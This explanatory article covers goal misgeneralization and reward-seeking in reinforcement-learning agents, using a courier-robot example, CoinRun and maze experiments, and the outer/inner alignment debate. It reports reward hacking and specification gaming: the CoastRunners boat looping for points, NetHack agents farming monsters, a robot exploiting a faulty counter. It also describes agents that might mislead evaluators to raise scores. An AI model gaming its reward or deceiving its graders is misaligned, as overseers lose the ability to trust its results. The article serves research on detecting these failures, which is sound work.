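# How reward-seeking generalizes when agents meet new environments with little experience

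## Background: rewards, goals and learning from a few episodes

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. After the software acts, it receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Designers choose the reward to represent something they want done, and training produces a system that scores well in the situations where it trained. In new situations, the system may keep doing what the designers wanted, or it may instead pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. The difference is hardest to detect, and hardest for the system to correct, when it gets only a few attempts in the new environment.

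### A courier robot and its red doors

Suppose a company trains a courier robot to carry parcels inside office buildings. Every parcel has an address label, and every door has a nameplate. A delivery counter gives the robot a reward of 1 when a parcel reaches the addressed door and 0 when it ends up anywhere else. In 98% of the training buildings, the addressed door is the only red door.

The agent is the robot, or more precisely the program that chooses its movements. Its environment is everything it acts on, including corridors, lifts, doors and parcels. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In modern systems a neural network usually computes the policy, and the network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, here the delivery of one parcel from the mailroom to a drop-off. The return is the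 total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so a quick delivery gives a higher return than a slow one. Training searches for a policy with a high average return over the training buildings.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That fairly describes what training optimizes, but it leaves open what the trained policy pursues outside the buildings where the robot was trained.

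Those buildings come from a distribution, a range of possible buildings in which some features are common and others rare. Distribution shift means that the agent later meets situations from a different distribution. A building can be new to the robot and still come from the original distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates tests in the training environment itself, in new environments from the same distribution, and in environments from a different one. If the company tests its robot in a hundred new buildings from the original distribution, a robot that just drives to red doors will deliver about 98 parcels correctly, and the company will probably be pleased with it.

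The intended goal is what the designers want the robot to achieve in training and afterwards, which here is delivering parcels to the addressed door. "Go to the red door" is a proxy goal, a different goal that leads to nearly the same behavior in training but not everywhere. A distinguishing situation is one where pursuing the two goals leads to different results, such as a building where the addressed door is blue and a red door stands across the hall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal theory on this idea, with an exact definition of a distinguishing level. As a rough illustration that leaves discounting aside, the red-door robot earns 0.98 per parcel in training and a robot that reads nameplates earns 1.00. Training rarely finds the best policy, and a procedure that stops within 0.02 of the best could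 produce either robot.

Whether an agent learns the intended goal or a proxy for it depends partly on which is easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn the proxy when it relies on features that are simpler or suit the network better, and when it gives more frequent feedback. For example, an agent may learn to go to a red door instead of the door with the right nameplate, because it can see the color from the far end of a corridor but has to read the nameplate.

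"Goal" here describes behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing that task well. This definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or to have anything like a desire for it.

### Failing, misdelivering and fooling the counter

Suppose the company now moves the robot to a building where addressed doors come in any color and red paint marks the electrical cupboards. The move can go badly in largely unrelated ways.

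The robot may stop being competent, for example by jamming itself in a revolving door or circling the lobby. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure.

A delivery robot in a new building may steer around people and take the lift to the right floor, but leave every parcel in front of an electrical cupboard. This is goal misgeneralization: the agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although its training reward was correct. The robot was never rewarded in training for leaving a parcel at a wrong door, whatever the door's colour. The standard laboratory case is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead.

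Suppose instead that the courier robot's counter is faulty and registers a parcel again each time the robot lifts it and puts it down. The robot can then get an excellent score by standing at one door and repeatedly lifting the same parcel. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means getting a high score from a flawed reward without doing what the designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from bugs in the environment, which designers fix by repairing it. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and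 the courier's faulty counter could be classed as either.

Proxy rewards are easy to confuse with proxy goals. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) say that hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect "proxy reward" leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their proxy is the reward that the designers wrote down, whereas a policy can come to pursue a proxy goal even when the designers wrote down the right reward.

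A tester who looks only at the score will confuse these cases. The jammed robot and the robot at the cupboards both score zero, while the robot fooling the counter appears to be the best courier in the fleet. To tell them apart, the tester has to check where the parcels went.

Shah and colleagues show the first two outcomes in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and in training a partner that knew the order led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

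Obvious fixes for this problem can also fail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how its actions change the world. If the agent is wrong about what is valuable, improving that model makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a courier that wrongly takes parcels to the cupboards would get them there sooner with a better floor plan.

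The definitions disagree on some cases. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent acts in a goal-directed way while earning low reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it there much faster than training from scratch. Suppose the courier never learned to read nameplates because red paint always sufficed. It misgeneralizes its goal under the first definition, but under the second it may just lack a skill. Anyone reporting such a result should try the tuning, or at least say which definition they use.

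### What can be sparse

"Little experience" covers several different shortages, and the courier can suffer from one without the others.

The first is a shortage of training situations that distinguish the two goals. Color and address disagree in only two buildings in a hundred, so even a million training deliveries may include few that bear on which one matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this shortage makes a policy with the wrong goal nearly optimal in training. Adding more buildings in the same proportions leaves the gap at 0.02. To test for this, the company should train several copies of the robot from scratch, varying only the share of buildings in which the addressed door is not red. It should then put every copy, with no further learning, into buildings where color and address disagree, and record where each one goes.

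A shortage of episodes after the move is a different problem, because training is over and the robot has, say, five deliveries in which to work out how the new building differs. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) addresses this by training an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one within a few episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which an agent must find a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. After meta-training, the agent finds the goal in a handful of episodes, while a standard algorithm starting from nothing may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. A test of this kind of adaptation holds training fixed and records where the robot takes each of the five parcels, since an average over all five would hide any change from the first to the last.

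Beck and colleagues describe some training set-ups in which every episode counts toward the score, and others in which the first K episodes of a trial do not, so that the agent can explore freely. Free exploration encourages risk. A courier trained that way might try a red door first just to find out what happens, so an early misdelivery would be weak evidence about its goal.

Finally, reward may be rare. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a dungeon game where the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. The courier's equivalent would be a counter that gives reward only after a full day of faultless rounds. A test of this keeps the buildings and the number of episodes the same and varies how often reward arrives. It also needs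 to check that the robot learned to deliver in ordinary buildings, because failure by a robot that never learned the job is not misgeneralization.

When reward is sparse, designers usually add rewards for intermediate steps, which can lead to reward hacking. In a 2021 NetHack competition, for example, many high-scoring agents, trained on game score, stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. A tester who finds bad behavior after such rewards are added should check them before blaming generalization.

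### Ways of adapting, and who sees the reward

The number of episodes after the move matters only if the agent can change its behavior in the new environment. Many agents cannot, because their designers froze the weights when training ended and the network has no memory. Such an agent's tenth delivery goes much like its first. Most of the agents Langosco and colleagues tested are like this.

In many systems, only the learning procedure uses the reward, and the policy network receives only the camera image. Introductions to the field, such as OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, instead describe an agent that perceives a reward signal from its environment. Beck and colleagues note that meta-RL differs from the usual settings by including the latest reward in what the agent observes. The agent needs this input because part of its task is to find out what earns reward. If a frozen courier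 without it leaves its parcel at the cupboard, the counter stays at zero but nothing inside the robot registers this, so it would be unfair to say that the robot ignored the evidence.

An agent that does adapt may do so through its weights. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), one of the two classic methods that Beck and colleagues explain, meta-training looks for starting weights from which a small amount of learning goes a long way. In the new building the robot makes deliveries with the starting weights φ₀. The learning procedure estimates from the rewards which change in the weights would raise the return fastest, and takes a step of size α in that direction:

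φ₁ = φ₀ + α × (gradient of the estimated return at φ₀)

The next delivery uses φ₁. Reward changes the robot's behavior through the update between episodes, but the policy still does not receive it as input while the robot drives down the corridor.

The other classic method, RL² (short for "Fast RL via Slow RL"), keeps the network's weights fixed after meta-training and relies on memory. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step. At each step, the network receives the current state of the environment, its own previous action and the previous reward. The internal state is not reset between episodes of the same trial, so a reward of zero at the red cupboard can affect where the agent takes the next parcel. This agent does see its reward while acting. Beck and colleagues warn that it may adapt poorly under distribution shift, when tasks fall outside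 the range it trained on.

A language model can adapt to a new task by reading text in its input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their history, with no change to their weights. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines the simplest version, in which a program writes out each past attempt and its reward as text and puts the whole list in the model's input before the next attempt. A courier run this way would start its fourth delivery by reading what it did on the first three and the reward for each, but it would not see the reward for the delivery in progress.

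*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also counts recurrent memory as in-context learning if it produces fast adaptation, and allows the context to hold demonstrations, summaries or task descriptions as well as rewards. The label "in-context" therefore does not show whether an agent sees its reward, which has to be checked from its inputs. For testing, it is more useful to distinguish agents by their training, because RL² learns over many tasks how to use a reward signal, whereas a general language model may have had no such training.

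An agent can also observe its reward and still not use it. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues received its past reward as an input but kept following the wrong partner.

### Earning reward and seeking it

If the courier starts reading nameplates in response to two zeros on the counter, it has used reward as information about the task, but that alone does not make reward its goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) contrasts two things that training might strengthen. The first is a habit triggered by context, such as grabbing trash whenever it comes into view (the paper's example) or steering toward red doors. The agent has such a habit because it earned reward in the past, but nothing in the habit refers to reward. The second is a motivation that favors whatever actions the system believes will lead to high reward. Reward-seeking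 is this second pattern, in which the system acts on beliefs about what will earn reward or a good grade, rather than merely behaving in ways that earned reward in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores or monitors it) and lets its beliefs about that grader guide its actions. This degree can vary across kinds of task within the same model. The paper leaves open whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

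Suppose a language model runs the courier and reads a maintenance note saying that the counter in this building credits any parcel left at reception. A robot with the red-door habit still goes to the red door, one that pursues the intended goal goes to the addressed door, and a reward-seeker leaves the parcel at reception. Before it read the note, the reward-seeker may have made perfect deliveries for months, with no reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat is the reverse case, because it hacked its reward but its circles in the lagoon can be explained without assuming it had beliefs about scoring.

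To correct the red-door habit, the company can add training buildings with blue and green doors, where the habit loses reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that the same remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a robot that correctly anticipates the counter gets full reward in the added buildings too. To distinguish this robot from one with the intended goal, the company would need a building where the counter is missing or wrong, or where the robot has a false belief about it. If the counter is missing or wrong, training has no correct reward with which to penalize reward-seeking. Training can penalize a robot that has a false belief, but this may correct the belief without removing the reward-seeking.

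## Turning the claim about reward and pursuit into testable questions

The courier company must build a counter that rewards the right deliveries and produce a robot that keeps making them in buildings where nobody has tried it. One claim about such projects is that specifying the right reward is easier than getting an agent to pursue it robustly. This claim draws on three papers that each argue something narrower. Critics reply that specifying the right reward may be harder, or that designers should not divide the work this way.

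### Where the claim comes from

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. In their method, a person judges the agent's behavior, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on the predictions. They assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". For example, a clerk who can't steer a delivery robot through a crowded lobby can still see whether the parcel reached the right office.

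That assumption compares judging a task with doing it, whereas the claim compares judging a task with getting a trained agent to keep doing it. The second comparison requires what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward that designers supply and the reward that the agent's behavior seems to maximize. Even a correct reward can leave a gap if it comes too rarely, if training stalls early, or if the agent explores too little to find the best policy. But the paper gives a reason to doubt the claim. A reward model has to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, and Leike and colleagues consider distribution shift a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy. Further training can sometimes repair a policy, as long as the reward model still works.

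*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the designers intend. A trained network may itself search for actions or plans that score high on some internal objective, and the inner alignment problem is then to make that objective match the training objective. In the paper's example, which resembles the courier's red doors, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to reach red things instead of doors.

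This definition of inner alignment does not cover a courier robot that steers toward red by reflex, because the robot has no internal objective to align. Shah and colleagues dropped this restriction by defining goals through behavior, and argued that a correct specification is not enough to produce correct goals. Their sphere-visiting agent pursued the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. It remains unclear whether the reward is generally the easier part to get right, because a correct reward is simple to program in a small simulated world, and in one of their grid worlds longer training episodes were enough to fix the behavior.

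Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) comes closest to reporting the claim from practice. By then Hubinger was using the terms more loosely. Outer alignment meant the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment meant the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. He judged that developers had already run into the inner problem but not really the outer one, because people could still check what models did, though that may not last. He also thought the inner failures so far had been the easy ones, since people could detect them.

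### The case against writing a reward that is safe to maximize

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes a plan that many readers take from these papers, which is to write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that an agent that cares about high evaluations will look for anything that produces them, including mistakes in the evaluation. Suppose designers want diamonds and score each plan by how many diamonds a very smart person expects from it. An agent that cares about the score can do as well by misleading that person as by making diamonds.

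The objective then has to be free of exploitable errors across every plan the agent can think of. Turner is 95 percent confident that such objectives will contain exploitable errors. He notes that nobody knows how to write a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. He suspects that writing one is harder than the whole of alignment.

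Turner also thinks it is unnecessary. Training uses reward to change the network, and he compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A dog trainer might give a dog a treat for lifting its front paws, as a step toward standing on its hind legs, even though lifted paws are not the goal. In one of Turner's thought experiments, a person watches an agent solve mazes through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it reaches the gold coin. The agent could fool the person by replacing the glass with a video display. But if training has made the agent want gold coins, it has no reason to do this.

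Turner reports a reply to this in a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable picture of his own view. The reply is that the thought experiment takes the gold-coin agent for granted, while in practice designers would need more reward data to rule out an agent that also goes for silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception. This moves the difficulty back to generalization. Turner places it there too, calling control over how an AI generalizes the bottleneck of the field, so he accepts about half of the claim.

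Others have objected that designers control rewards far better than they control what a network learns. Turner agrees, and also accepts that designers should reward winning in chess, where a program can check who won. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose account of the two-step plan Turner quotes, answered that the reward only has to track human preferences closely enough, in the states the agent can reach, that the agent cannot predict where the two differ.

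Much of this dispute depends on what "the right reward" means. It may be easy to write a reward that scores the training deliveries correctly, but nobody may be able to write one that stays correct when an agent searches for errors in it. Turner's argument mainly concerns the second kind of reward, and only for agents that care about their evaluations.

### How often designers get rewards wrong

Designers also make many mistakes that can be found without a clever agent searching for them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described rewards as attempts to capture an informal intention, and imagined a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of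 them.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The agent should stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53 percent of cases the reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under that reward kept the agent fed for fewer steps than was possible.

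When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of participants had a valid reward, but only 47 percent did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant's reward was 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for meeting only one of those conditions, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. When food is three steps from the water, the agent has about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of reaching it without becoming thirsty, and the trip is worth making. At nine steps the chance falls to about 39 percent (0.9⁹), and the best policy is to stay at the water, hungry, and collect 0.5.

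A simple reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants shaped the reward, adding hints meant to speed up learning. Most of them ranked how good each condition was, and only 30 percent mentioned how reward adds up over time.

A defender of the claim could point out that the experts had a correct reward available and spoiled it while trying to help the agent learn, so their errors partly reflect the difficulty of pursuit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimize but badly aligned and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Anyone who counts faulty rewards should therefore check whether the designer was also trying to make learning faster.

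People without AI training do not seem especially bad at writing rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), participants watched a video of a robot or self-driving car and wrote an objective meant to reproduce its behavior, either as a goal (a list of facts that should hold at the end) or as a table of rewards. In the main study, with 15 participants, 47 percent of the rewards were correct, compared with 18 percent of the goals. In two follow-ups, the formats did about equally well, with two thirds of the rewards correct. These results give some support to rewards as a format, but the tasks were simple and had no randomness, and many of the rewards were still wrong.

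Language models now write rewards as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains an agent on it and revises the code based on the results. According to the paper's introduction, such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But high scores did not guarantee sensible behavior. On a benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped along facing backward or rocked in place scored about as well. An assistive robot scratching an itch also scored well, though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. An odd gait may still be a way of walking, but plainly no one intended the robot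 to press that hard.

All of this research shows that people and language models often write faulty rewards. It does not measure how hard it is, on the same tasks, to get an agent to keep pursuing a correct reward, so it cannot show whether that is harder than writing one.

### Three questions instead of one claim

To rank the jobs, a tester must also be able to say which of them failed, and that can be hard. In *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused*, Rohin Shah (2023) imagines an AI that writes code changes. In training, people correctly judge which changes are useful and reward the AI for those. After deployment, it builds farms where people have to spend all day approving useless changes. If the reward was "usefulness", the reward was right and the agent failed to pursue it, but if the reward was "people approve", the agent pursued it perfectly. Training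 never included such a case, so it is consistent with both descriptions.

Shah described this scenario to more than ten alignment researchers, and most called it an outer failure. Almost all of them called a second version inner, although it was the same story with more detail. He considers asking whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad, but that leaves open what counts as bad feedback, and he advises against trying to sort every failure into outer or inner. Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, had proposed asking whether a failure came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to generalize in certain ways. There may be no single cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed reward and bad generalization can occur together. Writing the reward as a program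 avoids most of the ambiguity, because the program returns a value even in situations that never came up in training. A tester can then say in advance whether the reward is right in the new setting, and the claim splits into three questions.

If the reward is correct everywhere, does the agent pursue it in new settings? To test this, the company keeps an accurate counter, moves the robot to a building with blue doors and checks where it delivers the parcels. If the robot competently takes them to the wrong places, the error wasn't caused by a faulty counter.

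One testable question is how many rewards and environments designers must specify before an agent pursues the reward they intend. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designers want, given the training scenarios they had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infers a common one. Environments can thus serve as a rough common unit for measuring both reward design and training. One can count how many layouts designers must consider before their reward is right in all of them, and how many distinguishing situations the agent must train on before it pursues that reward. The unit is imperfect because a program can generate another thousand levels with little effort, whereas a person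 has to think about each new layout.

If the reward is wrong in the new setting, does the agent follow the reward or the intention? Suppose the new building's counter credits only parcels left at reception, though none is addressed there. This test needs an agent that can learn about the counter, either by receiving its reward as an input or by reading a description of the counter.

When the counter is accurate, following the reward and pursuing the intended goal lead to the same result. Given five parcels, a robot that does whatever the counter credits and a robot that tries to deliver to the right addresses both make five correct deliveries and earn five credits. With the faulty reception counter, the first robot earns five credits and delivers nothing, while the second makes five correct deliveries and earns no credit. A perfect result with the accurate counter therefore doesn't show which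 robot the company has. Making an agent learn faster from reward may even improve its result with the accurate counter and worsen it with the faulty one.

An agent that keeps the intended goal under a faulty reward is awkward evidence for the claim. It suggests that a reward has to be right only in training, which makes specification easier, but it also means that training produced robust pursuit of the intended goal, which the claim says is the hard part. That result would help Turner most. Other results bear on the claim more directly:

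| Question | Would support the claim | Would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| If the reward is correct everywhere, does the agent pursue it in new settings? | Competent agents pursue a proxy goal despite the correct reward | Agents reach the intended goal in nearly all distinguishing situations |
| How many rewards and environments must designers specify before it does? | Designers get the reward right after considering a few environments, but agents need many more | Agents need only a few distinguishing situations, while designers keep finding faults in the reward |
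| If the reward is wrong in the new setting, does the agent follow the reward or the intention? | The agent pursues a proxy goal that serves neither | The agent follows the faulty reward, so the designers' error decides the outcome |

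## Testing agents in generated levels where goal and proxy come apart

Video games with program-generated levels make it fairly easy to test whether an agent pursues a correct reward in new settings. The program can produce thousands of levels that vary randomly in most respects, while the tester controls the one feature that separates the intended goal from a proxy.

### Building the levels

The tester picks an intended goal that a program can check, such as collecting a coin, and then a feature that can coincide with it, such as the far right end of the level. In the training levels the coin always lies at that end, so the agent gets no evidence about whether reaching the coin or the end of the level earns the reward. In the test levels the coin can lie anywhere, and the reward still comes only from the coin. Platforms, pits and monsters vary at random in both sets, so the agent gets plenty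 of practice at moving around.

Moving the coin does not always separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a definition that helps here. Let V(π) be the average return that a policy π earns in a level under the intended goal, and let P(π) be its average return there under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes P also maximizes V. It is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that maximizes P satisfies

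V(π) < (highest possible V) − C

An agent that pursues the proxy, running to the end of the level, can still collect the coin by accident. If the coin lies on the only path to the end, every such agent that finishes the level will pick it up. If it lies on a side platform, one agent may jump through it while another passes underneath. A tester can find out how common this is by first running a simple scripted policy that heads for the end of each test level and counting the coins it collects.

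### Procgen and the number of training levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the coin game, CoinRun, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) because researchers usually tested agents in their training environments, which shows little about how the agents would do elsewhere. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all.

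*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. The standard benchmark at the time was a set of Atari games, in which an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations and may memorize a route. To show how misleading this can be, the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

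Even with training levels in random order, agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. Training at that scale takes a lot of compute, so the recommended benchmark uses 500 training levels. That is too few to test which goal an agent has learned, since an agent with so little practice may miss the coin only because it fell into a pit.

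Testing on standard Procgen levels also can't reveal a proxy goal in CoinRun, however many levels are used, because the same generator makes the training and test levels and always puts the coin at the far right.

### Three games with a changed generator

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the level generator between training and testing. They later added more experiments and a formal definition, and retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By default, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents saw only the current game frame and could not adapt during the test.

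In CoinRun, agents trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then played levels where it was in a random, reachable place. They generally ignored the coin. Sometimes an agent ran into it by accident, but often the agent missed it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way.

In the maze game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent still went to the corner. At least one of the team's agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares, did not always do this. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran it through about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In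 another maze experiment, an agent had to choose between a new object with the familiar color and one with the familiar shape, and it chose color in 89 percent of 102 trials.

In the third game, an agent earns reward by opening chests. Each chest uses up a key, and picking up a key earns nothing by itself. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and an agent could do well by collecting every key it saw. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

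Keys differ from the other proxies because an agent needs some of them to reach the intended goal. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it encountered them more often than it opened chests. A courier company could create the same problem by training a delivery robot in buildings with few access cards and many locked doors. In a building with a card on every desk, the robot might collect cards instead of making deliveries.

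### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

These experiments train agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Both are outputs of one network and share its lower layers.

For the final version of the paper, the researchers compared the critic's estimates across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic had also learned a proxy, which seemed to be the wall at the end.

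The researchers then made that wall permeable. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor pursuing the critic's proxy should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so this actor's proxy was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall".

Ordinary levels could not have shown this, because moving right and reaching the wall produce the same behavior when the wall is solid. A tester who wants to identify the proxy, rather than only show that the agent lacks the intended goal, has to build levels where the candidate proxies lead to different behavior. The result is also a reason not to infer an agent's goal from its critic. The researchers point out that an actor might misgeneralize even when the critic has learned the true values.

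### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of training levels, then tested them all in levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent reached the end without the coin and, separately, how often it died or got stuck before reaching either. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels cut how often agents reached the end without it to roughly a third, and higher percentages reduced this further. However, agents died or got stuck more often, possibly because finding a coin takes more skill than running right. Counting only the coins collected would therefore have missed part of the change in what the agents were trying to do.

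Two percent of 100,000 levels is still about 2,000 levels. A game can easily generate that many, but training an agent in that many office buildings would be difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested smaller percentages in gridworld versions of these tasks.

Another way to vary training is to move the coin a little in every level. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs per condition. When they placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere in the level, even where no coin had appeared in training.

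### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

The number of coins an agent collects says surprisingly little about whether it was after them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard *CoinRun* agent in the usual way and tested it in 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A blind policy that picks at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The researchers think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When they looked at individual runs, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

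The researchers also trained an agent that sought the coin. Their company's proprietary method inferred two possible rewards from unlabeled images of the new levels, a person picked the right one, and the agent trained on it further. This agent went back for coins it had passed, but it collected the coin in only 71.70 percent of levels. A tester who expected a coin-seeking agent to score near 100 percent would have misjudged both agents.

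*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) puts comparisons like this on a scale, where 0 stands for random actions and 1 for the performance an agent would reach if it fully used its capabilities. A rough version for CoinRun can take the blind policy as 0 and the coin-seeking agent as 1. The standard agent then scores

(59.13 − 55.50) / (71.70 − 55.50) ≈ 0.22

and even this may reflect better dodging more than any interest in coins. The coin-seeking agent had extra training in the new levels, so it is only a stand-in for what the standard agent could have done.

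Making the coin invisible is an easier check. When Shah and colleagues did this, their original agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it must have been getting coins by accident.

These checks show that the agent isn't pursuing the coin. To show that it is still competent, the tester also has to count how often it reaches the end of the level, which is the proxy goal, and see how it handles obstacles. In videos from Shah and colleagues, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, with a reward of zero. The tester should also run the agent in new levels with the coin at the far right. If it fails in these too, it probably never learned to play well enough for the test to be informative. Langosco and colleagues give an example of lost competence, which they produced by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image.

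The last comparison is with an agent that trained on distinguishing levels. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agents that trained with the coin in the rightmost 20 percent serve this purpose. The comparison is needed because a coin on a high ledge may be harder to reach than one on the ground at the end, and the original agent never practiced such jumps. If an agent with the same network and the same amount of training collects these coins, the levels are not too hard for that kind of agent. This doesn't prove that the original agent had the skill, so Shah and colleagues' definition also depends on whether a little tuning would bring it out.

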